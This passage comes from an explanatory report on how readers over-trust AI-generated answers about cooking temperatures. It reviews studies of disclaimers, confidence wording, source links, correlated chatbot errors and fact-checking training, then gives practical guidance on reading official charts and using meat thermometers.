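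In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured what people did with such answers. They gave 308 people questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain more water. Each question came with a reply from an imaginary AI system called Theta. The reply was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

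| What Theta's reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what participants already thought.

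Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. It also made people much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, apparently because the explanation satisfied them whether or not it was true. When Theta was wrong and there were no links, 65% would have asked one after a bare answer, compared with 28% after an answer with an explanation.

Tone also affects whether readers notice an error. In an interview for Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw said that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". This makes errors harder to notice because hesitation is often a useful sign that a person is guessing.

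### Disclaimers

A company's simplest option is to tell readers that the answer may be wrong. In 2026 the Guardian examined how Google does this for medical questions. The Irish Examiner's reprint, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reports that no disclaimer appeared with the first part of the advice. Readers saw one only if they clicked "Show more" and reached the end of the longer text, where it was in smaller, lighter type. The disclaimer advised them to consult a professional and warned that "AI responses may include mistakes".

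Google didn't deny any of this, but replied that its Overviews frequently recommend medical attention in the summary itself when appropriate. The studies by Agnoli and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues support that claim for emergencies, but not for routine questions about babies and pregnancy, where safeguards were rare.

Several experts told the Guardian that the disclaimer should be more prominent. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT argued that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust and lead them to read more critically. Sonali Sharma of Stanford University said that a summary at the top of the page that looks complete reassures people, which discourages them from clicking through to the disclaimer. Both arguments are plausible, and Google could easily move the text. But the article reports no test of whether a more prominent disclaimer would change what people do.

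The closest test is in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), by Li and Aral, who showed search answers to 4,927 American adults and asked how much they trusted the answers. Some participants also saw Google's explanation of how AI Overviews work, including their advantages and drawbacks. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust, but people with less education became more willing to share the answers after seeing it. The explanation also praises the quality of Google's web results, so a plain warning might work better.

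A warning that appears on every answer also doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, since it looks the same under 165°F as under 145°F. Suppose that 95 of 100 answers are right, and that a disclaimer reduces the share people accept from 90% to 70%, for right and wrong answers alike. People would then doubt 19 more right answers and one more wrong one. The extra doubt may be worthwhile if they respond by opening a chart, since checking takes a minute and food poisoning can last for days, but if they guess instead, they will mostly replace right answers with worse ones.

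The usual advice to consult a professional also doesn't much help someone who is cooking. A line such as "Check this against the official temperature chart", with a link to the chart, would at least give the cook a way to check the temperature.

### Wording that expresses doubt

Doubt is more informative when a system expresses it only about answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that began with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

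People respond strongly to such wording. A table in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer depending on the words that introduced it:

| Introduction | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The 4% is not necessarily good news, because almost everyone would also disregard the correct answer of 165°F if a model introduced it with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The phrases also don't form a simple scale, since people relied less on answers introduced with "pretty sure" than on those introduced with "I would answer", which expresses no level of confidence.

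A 2024 experiment by Kim and other colleagues also tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to a summary by Spatharioti and colleagues, these phrases reduced overreliance, but how well they worked depended on the exact wording.

Labels below the answer had much less effect in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. People rated answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 for accuracy, and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The researchers put both labels on right and wrong answers, and the labels changed ratings of each by a similar amount. An inaccurate label would therefore mislead people about as much as an accurate one would help them.

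People also disagree about what confidence percentages mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about designs that included an "85%" confidence rating. Some understood such a rating as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to, even though the rating was meant to help people decide when to check.

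### Colored highlights

Highlighting the doubtful part of an answer can work better than labeling the whole answer. In their second car experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues divided 120 people into three groups. The first saw plain answers. The second saw a measurement highlighted in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. The third saw only the red highlighting. In the last round, when the model made its mistake, 26% of the first group chose the right car, compared with 58% of the second and 53% of the third.

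The highlights worked because they led people to ask follow-up questions. Among those with highlights who asked for the whole comparison in one question, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up in the second round, when the answer was right, compared with 15 of 31 in the third round, when it was wrong. Unlike a general disclaimer, the red highlights directed most of the extra checking to wrong answers.

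The researchers had made the task easier than real life, though. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question in the last round, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. They also chose a mistake to which the model assigned low confidence. A model that copies 145°F from a chart extract without its row label would probably assign the number very high confidence, because the number appears in the text it was given, so the system might color the wrong temperature green.

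Li and Aral got a less encouraging result from highlights in search answers. Marking uncertain passages in orange reduced people's trust, whether or not confident passages were marked in green. People who saw highlights also clicked less and spent less time on the answers. Spatharioti and colleagues gave their car buyers a choice with a right answer and a tool for finding it, whereas Li and Aral asked people to rate answers on subjects such as gun control and inflation. Doubt could lower those ratings, but there was no decision for it to improve. A cook who needs a temperature is more like the car buyers, provided there is time to look again.

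### Links to sources

Links can make a wrong answer easier to detect or easier to believe. Li and Aral gave some participants answers with links, some of which were broken or led to invented sources. Links increased trust on average, and invalid links increased it as much as valid ones. The effect was clear for questions about jobs and inflation but not for one about how often adults need vaccines, which was the closest of the nine subjects to food safety.

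In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links improved people's answers. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links lowered agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with its right answers from 67% to 73%. But when the wrong answers had links, people also rated them as better justified (3.9 out of 7, compared with 2.8 without links) and were more confident in their own final answers. Some participants wrote that links alone made an answer more credible.

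The benefit depended partly on people opening the links, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful in general, so opening the links may not explain the whole difference. Most answers from people who clicked were still wrong in these cases, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

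In ordinary searches, people open links less often than the participants did, and the links are less dependable. Participants opened at least one link in about a quarter of the cases where they had some, while Pew Research Center found that people clicked on a summary's links in 1% of visits. Oumi and Agnoli et al. both found that the links under real summaries often fail to support the summary's claims. For most readers, a link under a wrong temperature probably only makes it more credible.

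Showing the evidence beside the answer might help more than a bare link. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts from the source because these were easier to check. For cooking temperatures, an Overview could show the row of the official chart its number came from. A cook who saw "steaks, chops and roasts" next to 145°F would have a good chance of noticing that chicken wasn't listed.

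### Contradictions within an answer

A reader can sometimes catch a mistake without knowing the right answer or opening another page, when the answer contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which means roughly half of South America's people live in Brazil.

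Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction of this kind. People agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in text from ChatGPT, so the two groups of answers concerned different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems could highlight contradictions for the reader. They didn't test this, but it could help many readers, since most people in the experiment missed or ignored the contradictions.

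A highlight of this kind would have shown readers that GPT-4's contradictory answer about steak needed checking, though not which claim to follow. Highlights would not help with advice that is unsafe but consistent, such as cooking chicken to 145°F and resting it for three minutes.

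## Deciding what to check, and checking it against a source

A wrong cooking temperature often looks just like a right one, so a cook can't wait for an answer to seem suspicious before checking it. An Education Week article (2024) raises the same objection to MIT professor Hal Abelson's advice that students doubt "something that sounds fishy".

It is safer to start by considering how much harm a mistake could do. Checking then involves four steps, each of which can fail: the cook decides whether the answer is worth checking, reads it for missing details, looks for the temperature on the linked page, and finds the food on an official chart.

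### Is the answer worth checking?

A check is worth making if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. For a cooking temperature, that average is

harm prevented = p × r × H × n

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong in a dangerous direction, r is the chance that one serving cooked that way makes somebody ill, H is how long the illness lasts, and n is the number of servings. The formula assumes that the check always catches the error. A check that catches half of all errors is worth half as much.

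Most of the inputs below are illustrative guesses. Nobody has measured p for cooking questions, so the chicken rows use 1%. According to CDC's *Chicken and Food Poisoning*, one in 25 packages of chicken at the grocery store is contaminated with *Salmonella*. If one in four undercooked servings from such packages caused illness, r would be 1%. Three days of illness is 4,320 minutes, so checking prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.01 × 4,320 = 0.43 minutes, or 26 seconds, of illness per serving.

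The row for a pregnant or frail guest assumes that illness is twice as likely and lasts 30 days. For trivia, p is the 9% that Oumi measured for AI Overviews, r is a 5% chance that the mistake matters, and H is ten minutes of embarrassment.

| Use of the answer | p | r | H | n | Harm prevented | If 10 times lower | If 10 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trivia question | 9% | 5% | 10 min | 1 | 3 s | 0.3 s | 27 s |
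| Chicken, one healthy adult, one dinner | 1% | 1% | 3 days | 1 | 26 s | 3 s | 4 min |
| Chicken, family of four, weekly for a year | 1% | 1% | 3 days | 208 | 90 min | 9 min | 15 h |
| Chicken, one pregnant or frail guest, one dinner | 1% | 2% | 30 days | 1 | 9 min | 52 s | 86 min |

Opening a chart takes about a minute. The family's weekly chicken is worth that minute in every column. For the frail guest, the check is clearly worthwhile unless the inputs are ten times too high, in which case its benefit roughly equals the time it takes. For one dinner for one healthy adult, the check may or may not be worthwhile. The trivia question isn't worth checking in any column, although its answer is nine times as likely to be wrong.

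The lower column is worth taking seriously because r is probably too high. CDC estimates that about 1 million people in the United States get sick from contaminated poultry each year, or roughly one person in 340. If each American ate even one undercooked serving a year, r could not be much above 0.3%. On the other hand, three days is too short an average if some illnesses are fatal. If one in a thousand were fatal and each death meant 30 years of life lost, the average harm would rise by 11 days.

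Checking a chicken temperature is therefore worthwhile mainly because a cook who learns a wrong number will probably use it for years, and one check corrects it for all of those dinners. With a printed chart on the fridge, a check takes only a few seconds, which makes it worthwhile even for a single dinner under the original assumptions.

Whether trivia is worth checking also depends on how it will be used. For someone engraving a museum's opening date on a plaque, a mistake is certain to matter and might waste ten hours of work. At the same 9% error rate, it is then worth spending up to 54 minutes checking the date.

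This way of deciding breaks down when people take a safety question for an ordinary recipe question and never think about the harm.

### Read the answer for what is missing

Rereading the answer takes a few seconds. The cook only has to notice which details are missing and doesn't need to know the right temperature.

| Detail | What to do if the answer omits it |
|---|---|
| Food and cut | Look up the exact food, and whether it is whole or ground |
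| Internal or oven temperature | Don't use the number for either until another page settles it |
| Unit | Convert it both ways and see which result makes sense for cooked meat |
| Hold time | Treat any figure below the chart's as incomplete |
| Country | Compare the number with the chart for the country you are cooking in |
| Date | Assume that the figure may be an old one |

An answer that leaves out details isn't necessarily wrong. "Chicken is safe at 165°F" omits the country, the date and where to measure the temperature, but 165°F is correct in the United States and requires no hold time.

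An answer can include every detail on the checklist and still be dangerous. "In the United States, as of 2026, cook chicken thighs to an internal temperature of 145°F and rest them for three minutes" would pass, even though that temperature is too low for chicken. Reading for gaps catches vague answers and helps the cook know what to look for in a source, but it can't replace checking the source.

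### Find the number on the cited page

If the answer has links, the cook can open the page cited for the temperature and use the browser's search to find the number. The cook also needs to read the row label, column heading and surrounding sentences to see which food the number applies to and whether it comes with a time. These checks catch temperatures that the model has given for the wrong food and numbers that aren't on the page.

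Few people do this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same 1% click rate as Pew, probably from the same browsing data.

The cited page may also be one the reader wouldn't otherwise see. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an Overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Nearly 30% of the sites the Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. The cited sites were more credible overall than the ordinary results, whereas Agnoli and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction for health questions. Both findings may be right, because the two studies used very different queries.

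Finding the number on the cited page shows that the page supports the answer, not that the answer is correct, since even a credible site may have an old page with an outdated number. If the number isn't there, the cook has learned only that the link doesn't support it. For common kinds of meat, checking the official chart is quicker than checking the cited page. The cited page matters more for questions that no chart covers.

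### Look up the official chart

The cook should find the chart on the food-safety agency's own site, because typing the question into a search engine again is likely to bring up another summary. The United States has two suitable pages, *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature* and USDA's *Safe Minimum Internal Temperature Chart*.

Both have a date at the bottom. The first was last reviewed on 21 November 2024, and USDA updated the second on 14 April 2025. Both dates are recent enough in December 2026, since the poultry figure has stood since 2006 and the pork figure since 2011. An undated chart, or a photograph of one on a blog, may predate those changes.

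The charts agree on ordinary meat and poultry but differ slightly elsewhere. Only the first lists rabbit and venison, at 160°F. For plain eggs, its standard is a firm yolk and white, while USDA's is 160°F. The charts' agreement on chicken isn't strong evidence in itself, because both are US government pages and the first links to USDA's own material. Checking the second chart does, however, guard against misreading the first.

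In its chart, USDA also tells cooks to bring food to the listed temperature before taking it off the heat, an instruction that a summary could easily drop. A recipe that has the cook remove chicken at 155°F and rely on it to warm further therefore departs from the advice, even if the method works.

Checking a chart can fail in other ways. Someone in a hurry may read the wrong row, or use the American chart in Britain. The short charts don't cover chicken held at 150°F in a water bath, so the cook needs the longer USDA tables of hold times. Even with the right chart, only a thermometer can show whether the thigh in the pan has reached the temperature.

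### Why a second AI answer is a weak check

Asking the chatbot again, or asking a different one, is a weaker check if both answers could be wrong for the same reason. A check is independent if it would not fail for the same reason as the answer it tests.

Suppose two systems each get 500 of 10,000 cooking questions wrong. In the middle column of the table below, their errors are independent, but whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong number, which is the worst case for someone relying on agreement. In the right-hand column, 400 of each system's errors have a shared cause, such as an outdated page that both retrieve, and each system makes its other 100 errors alone.

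| Out of 10,000 questions | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,400 |
| Both wrong, same number | 25 | 400 |
| One right, one wrong | 950 | 200 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Errors of the first system that the second exposes | 475 of 500 | 100 of 500 |

Agreement between two systems cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 5% to 0.3% if their errors are independent, but only to 4.1% if their errors are mostly shared. The smaller reduction is hardly worth the effort of asking a second system. A third system that reads the same outdated page wouldn't expose any of the 400 shared errors.

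Disagreement is informative in both cases, because when the two numbers differ, the chance that the first is wrong rises from 5% to 50%. The cook can't tell which system is right, so it is time to check the chart. Taking a vote among several chatbots instead would discard that information.

A second chatbot that exposes a fifth of the errors is worth a fifth as much as a chart that exposes them all, according to the formula for deciding whether to check. The chatbot also takes about as long to consult as the chart.

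#### How much real models' errors overlap

The figure of 400 shared errors is invented, but there is good evidence that models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In another test, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, two models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

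When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. Accurate models were also more likely to do this than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies, which is more worrying for anyone who consults two leading chatbots. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

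The researchers also tested having one model mark another's answers. The marking model gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. If someone pastes a temperature into a second chatbot and asks "Is this right?", the chatbot may accept a wrong temperature for the same reason.

An earlier comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The answer key may have been wrong for some of those questions, which would make the models look worse than they are.

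None of this gives the chance that an agreed answer about chicken is wrong. The 60% applies only when both models are wrong, and they may rarely be wrong about such a well-known fact. Multiple-choice questions also limit the possible wrong answers. But meat has only a few plausible wrong temperatures, most of them correct for another food, so two models could easily give the same wrong one.

#### Asking the same model many times

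Repeating a question tests whether a model is consistent. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected by putting the same hard questions to models 50 times each. More consistent answers were more often right in all twelve comparisons, but the link was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. (A correlation of 1 would mean that consistency ranked the questions perfectly.)

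The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent on graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Its most frequent answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so a user who accepted only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate by just four percentage points. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every student who tried them.

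A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, did better when the students had it reason step by step. Its consistent answers were wrong 28% of the time. In a small follow-up with three Claude models, the figure ranged from 20% to 43%.

These percentages don't measure how often a model gives the wrong cooking temperature for chicken. The questions were extremely hard, newer models have replaced GPT-4.1, and part of its consistency came from the order of the answer options, which a cooking question doesn't have. The reason for the failure still applies, though. Repeating a question reveals when a model is guessing at random, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays for Kalai, but not when it makes the same mistake every time.

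A search summary can also repeat an error because asking again usually retrieves many of the same pages. Rewording the question is a slightly better test than repeating it, since it can change which pages come up. A second chatbot is most useful for finding the official page, as long as the cook then opens it and reads the relevant row.

Relying on a chatbot as the checker may also weaken people's own judgment over time. MIT News describes research in which people who used AI to verify facts became 15% worse at spotting fake news without it. People learned more from systems that asked questions than from systems that supplied the verdict.

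### Can people learn to check?

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, then at Stanford, watched professional fact checkers, history professors and students from an elite university evaluate unfamiliar websites. The professors and students tended to stay on the page and judge it by its design, web address and self-description. The fact checkers left almost immediately and opened new tabs to find out who was behind the site. Wineburg and McGrew called the fact checkers' method lateral reading.

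#### What the trials found

The best-known classroom trial took place in 2019 in the six high schools of an urban district in the American Midwest. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 students who had six lessons in these methods with 228 who had the usual government class. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that the students who had the lessons doubled their scores. They still earned only half the available points. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the study, which matters because the lessons taught students how to judge Google's search results.

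The researchers also tried the method in an online college nutrition course (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *Lateral reading*). Before taking four one-hour modules, three of the 87 students left a doubtful climate website to look it up. Afterwards 67 did, and average scores on the whole test rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The study had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from practice with the test.

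Of those 67 students, only 36 correctly questioned the site. The other 31 looked elsewhere and still trusted the site, or rejected it for an irrelevant reason. It is easier to teach students to leave a page than to teach them how to decide what to believe afterwards. Cooking temperatures avoid much of this difficulty because there is an obvious page to check.

In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of teaching people to judge sources, with 17,120 participants. The 14 studies that taught lateral reading had an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.75). If scores follow a bell curve, an average trained person would do better than about 71% of untrained people. The average effect for all methods was 0.42 standard deviations, or 0.36 after one correction for possible publication bias.

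Results vary widely around the average. The 95% prediction interval for a new trial of lateral reading runs from −0.34 to 1.44, so it could show a large benefit or some harm. Across all methods, training changed how people searched (0.51) more than how well they told credible sources from unreliable ones (0.29), the same gap that the nutrition students showed.

Most of those studies took place in schools and universities. A newer trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, is less encouraging. One group learned to look up news outlets, and another learned to search for evidence about a particular claim, which is closer to what a cook has to do. Both groups improved slightly, but not all of the improvements were statistically distinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, the trained groups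 no longer differed detectably from the control group, partly because all the groups had improved.

#### Training for AI answers

Teachers can get lessons that apply lateral reading to AI. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute class, and Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* has students investigate a chatbot's statements. Neither is a trial, and no published trial seems to have taught people lateral reading and then measured whether they caught wrong AI answers.

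With an Overview, the reader has to adapt this skill and trace the individual claim, because looking up who is behind the answer only leads to Google, whereas the same search on a website can reveal an oil company or a food lobby.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a trial in which 552 American adults practiced judging ten health claims. Some saw an AI's verdict first, some saw the evidence first, and some practiced with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without AI. Seeing the evidence first gave no detectable advantage over seeing the verdict first. The evidence-first group's odds of a correct judgment were about 21% lower, though the confidence interval just included no difference. The AI's verdicts during practice were always correct, so the trial couldn't show whether either method helps people catch a wrong one.

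Bink and Kruschwitz (2026) built a chat assistant that helps users evaluate information instead of giving them the answer. They compared it with two other interfaces in a randomized trial with 261 people. Users engaged deeply with the assistant, but that alone doesn't show that they caught more wrong answers.

Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, studied a decision that comes before any checking, which is whether to ask ChatGPT at all. They gave Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions, and analyzed the responses of 592 people. The main outcome was whether people intended to ask ChatGPT about lower-risk and higher-risk situations, which doesn't measure whether they would notice a wrong number in an answer.

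On this evidence, a single lesson probably won't make most people reliable checkers for long. Using one dependable page they've been given is much easier than learning to judge any page they find, though nobody seems to have tested this for cooking.

### Three answers put through the steps

The answers below are invented, and so are the pages they link to, unless the text names a real page. The cook is in the United States.

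An AI tells a cook, "Chicken thighs are done at 145°F." The cook makes thighs most weeks for a family of four, so it's well worth taking a minute to check. The answer includes the food, the cut and the unit, but omits where to measure and how long the meat must stay at 145°F.

Suppose the link leads to *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature*. On that page, "145" appears in the rows for steaks, roasts and chops, for raw ham, and for fish. Thighs are in the poultry row, at 165°F. The page is an excellent source, but it contradicts the answer. USDA's chart also gives 165°F.

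The cook should use 165°F. Cooking to 145°F would be safe only if the food were held at that temperature for many minutes, and the cook shouldn't try it based on an answer that gives no hold time. If a second chatbot also gave 145°F, it might have lost the same row label.

**"Cook pork chops to an internal temperature of 160°F."** This error can only dry out the meat, but the cook doesn't know that before checking a source. The answer is more complete than the one about chicken and lacks only the country and the date.

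Here the cited page gives false reassurance. Suppose it is USDA's old handout, *Temperature Rules!*, which lists 160°F for pork chops. An official source then supports the claim, and several chatbots that had retrieved the handout would give the same figure. Only the current chart shows that the recommended temperature is now 145°F with a three-minute rest.

The cook can safely follow the answer, though the chop will be drier. Anyone who switches to the newer figure also needs the rest time, because "145°F" alone would replace a safe answer with an incomplete one. Canada still advises 160°F. A British cook would need to keep the chop at 160°F for about a minute and a half, based on the times in the UK guidance.

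The AI-generated answer is "For a medium burger, aim for 145°F." It is worth checking even for a single meal because one of the guests is pregnant. The answer omits what the burger is made of and how long to hold it at that temperature.

Suppose the link opens a guide to grilling steak that gives the number, but for sirloin. Both official charts give 160°F for ground meat.

The USDA table for cooked beef shows roughly how large the mistake is. It requires four minutes at 145°F for a 6.5-log reduction in *Salmonella*, or about 0.6 minutes for each tenfold reduction. At that rate, a burger that stays at 145°F for half a minute gets a reduction of about 0.8 logs, which leaves roughly 15% of the bacteria alive. This estimate leaves out bacteria killed while the burger was heating.

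The cook still has to know what the burger is made of. The 160°F in the "ground meat" row is right for beef, but that row doesn't apply to turkey, which needs 165°F.

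## Measuring the food

The cook with the beef burger now has the right target, 160°F, and can use a thermometer to check whether the burger has reached it. Checking the target itself still requires an official chart, because a thermometer measures only the burger's temperature.

Measuring can even make a wrong target more dangerous. A cook with a good thermometer who has read that chicken is done at 145°F will take it off the heat at exactly that temperature. Someone who believes the same answer but goes by eye may well leave it on longer. According to Safefood's *Meat thermometers key to safe summer BBQs* (2026), 87% of adults in an Irish survey admitted to cooking meat for longer than necessary to be sure it was done. But a correct temperature isn't much use to a cook who never measures.

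### Color, juices, texture and time

Raw beef gets its red color from a pigment called myoglobin, which turns brown when the meat cooks. It also turns brown after long contact with air, as FSIS's *Color of Cooked Ground Beef as It Relates to Doneness* explains, so ground beef that has browned in the fridge can look done before it is fully cooked. When USDA researchers cooked fresh patties from beef bought around the country, more than a quarter turned brown before they reached 160°F. In some studies, patties looked well done at 131°F.

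Color can also make safe beef look undercooked. Beef that is very lean or less acidic than usual can stay pink above 160°F, so a cook who waits for the pink to go will dry out a burger that was already safe. Until June 1997, FSIS told people without a thermometer to cook burgers until the center and the juices were no longer pink. It dropped that advice because of the research on color.

Langsrud, Sørheim and colleagues (2020), in *Cooking chicken at home*, tested the usual signs that chicken is done. They first filmed 75 households in France, Norway, Portugal, Romania and the UK, each cooking a chicken meal. Forty cooks went by time, relying on experience. Thirty-four checked the color of the outside, 33 the color of the inside, and 30 the texture. Most combined several methods. Only one, a 70-year-old Norwegian woman, used a thermometer.

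In the laboratory, the researchers injected raw breast fillets with *Salmonella* or *Campylobacter*, about two million cells per gram. They fried the fillets on a hot plate until the coldest part of the center reached a set temperature, up to 70°C (158°F). They then took samples within 20 seconds and counted the surviving bacteria. They cooked other fillets to measure color and texture.

Most of the color change had happened by 55°C (131°F). At 65°C (149°F), when the fillets were already pale, the center had lost only about 2 logs of *Salmonella*, so about one cell in a hundred was still alive. At 70°C (158°F), the survivors in the center were too few to detect, which meant a reduction of at least 4 logs.

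The other signs were no more reliable. The juices were so pale at every temperature that the instrument couldn't measure their color. Cutting the cooked meat took 9.8 newtons of force at 55°C and 12.5 at 70°C, a difference the researchers doubted most people could feel. Cooking times varied widely even when a trained technician fried fillets of similar weight in the same way to the same temperature.

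Some official advice still relies on these signs. Safefood tells people without a thermometer to cut into the meat and check that it is piping hot, with no pink and with clear juices. Only "piping hot" has much to do with temperature, and people will disagree about what it means.

Looking at the meat is still worthwhile, because visibly raw chicken needs more cooking whatever the thermometer shows. But the absence of pink doesn't prove that the chicken is safe.

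### Bacteria on the surface

Langsrud and colleagues also object to thermometers. Where the fillets had touched the hot plate, the surface lost more than 4 logs of bacteria even when the center had reached only 50°C (122°F). Where they hadn't touched it, the reduction was less than 3 logs, and some bacteria survived with the center at 70°C. This matters because most of the bacteria on a whole fillet are on its surface. A German study they cite found up to 40,000 *Campylobacter* on the surface of a fillet and no more than 100 inside. A 3-log reduction would leave 40 of those 40,000 alive.

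They conclude that measuring the center isn't enough on its own to ensure the food is safe. That seems to contradict the official American advice in FSIS's *Kitchen Thermometers*, which calls a food thermometer "the only reliable way to ensure safety".

The experiment is weaker evidence against the American advice than it first appears. The researchers cooked the fillets to only 70°C, four degrees below the US figure for poultry, and sampled them at once, whereas British advice is to keep food at 70°C for two minutes. They also included an unusually heat-resistant strain of *Salmonella*, which made up most of the survivors they identified after cooking. Ordinary strains would probably have survived less well. But heating the center by four more degrees wouldn't guarantee that the whole surface got hot, and the researchers didn't test whether it would.

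In its 2021 guideline for meat plants, FSIS warns that a hot oven and a hot center aren't enough if the air is dry, because evaporation cools the surface of the meat as sweat cools skin. The advice for home cooks leaves this out, presumably to keep it simple.

A cook can follow both sources by measuring the center and making sure every side gets direct heat, by turning the pieces onto their edges or finishing them in a simmering sauce. Of the 75 households, 23 deliberately heated their chicken a second time, often by frying and then stewing it. Checking the surfaces by eye also helps, since the undercooked ones in the experiment were sometimes pink and glossy.

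The researchers' own advice for judging the center is less convincing. They recommend looking for pale meat with a coarse, fibrous structure in the thickest part. The fibers appeared at higher temperatures than the color change, but began to show at about 65°C, when one *Salmonella* cell in a hundred was still alive. The researchers themselves say that using texture this way needs more study.

### Taking a reading

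The probe should go into the thickest part of the meat, away from bone, fat and gristle. *Kitchen Thermometers* gives more detail for particular foods.

| Food | Where to measure |
|---|---|
| Whole chicken or turkey | Innermost part of the thigh and of the wing, and thickest part of the breast |
| Stuffing inside a bird | The center of the stuffing |
| Chicken pieces | Thickest part, clear of the bone |
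| Burger, chop or boneless breast | The center, going in through the side if the piece is thin |
| Roast | The middle, and several places if the shape is uneven |
| Casserole | The center or the thickest part |

The cook should take readings in several places and go by the lowest, because the target temperature applies to the coldest part of the food and one high reading doesn't show that the rest is as hot.

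Thin food is the hardest to measure correctly. USDA's *Do You Know the Correct Place to Insert Your Food Thermometer?* (2023) describes a study in which researchers watched people cook raw breakfast sausage in a test kitchen. Half of the participants used a thermometer on a patty, but 92% of those wrongly inserted it from the top, which left part of the probe outside the meat. Only about 4% of all participants therefore measured the patty properly.

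The error is worst with a dial thermometer, which has a metal coil that averages the temperature along two inches or more of the stem. If half the coil is above the patty, half the reading comes from the air over the pan. Inserting the stem from the side puts the whole coil in the meat. Most digital thermometers sense only near the tip, so they suit thin food better. With either kind, it is easiest to lift the patty onto a clean plate, measure it, and put it back if it isn't hot enough.

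For food too thin to measure, such as bacon, FSIS suggests that processing plants cook one slice cut twice as thick and measure that. If the thick slice is hot enough, the thinner ones should be too. Folding a thin slice around the probe gives inaccurate readings.

The reading also needs time to settle:

- 2 to 5 seconds for a thermocouple, the fastest digital type
- about 10 seconds for a thermistor, the other common digital type
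- 15 to 20 seconds for an instant-read dial
- 1 to 2 minutes for a dial made to stay in the oven.

A cold probe reads too low until it settles, which at worst leads to overcooking. But when the cook moves the probe from a hot spot to a cooler one, an early reading will be too high.

Besides a thermometer, the cook needs a timer for the three-minute rest of a steak, chop or roast, and for any chicken cooked below 165°F. If a reading is too low, the probe has been in undercooked meat and needs washing in hot soapy water before it goes back in.

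### Testing the thermometer

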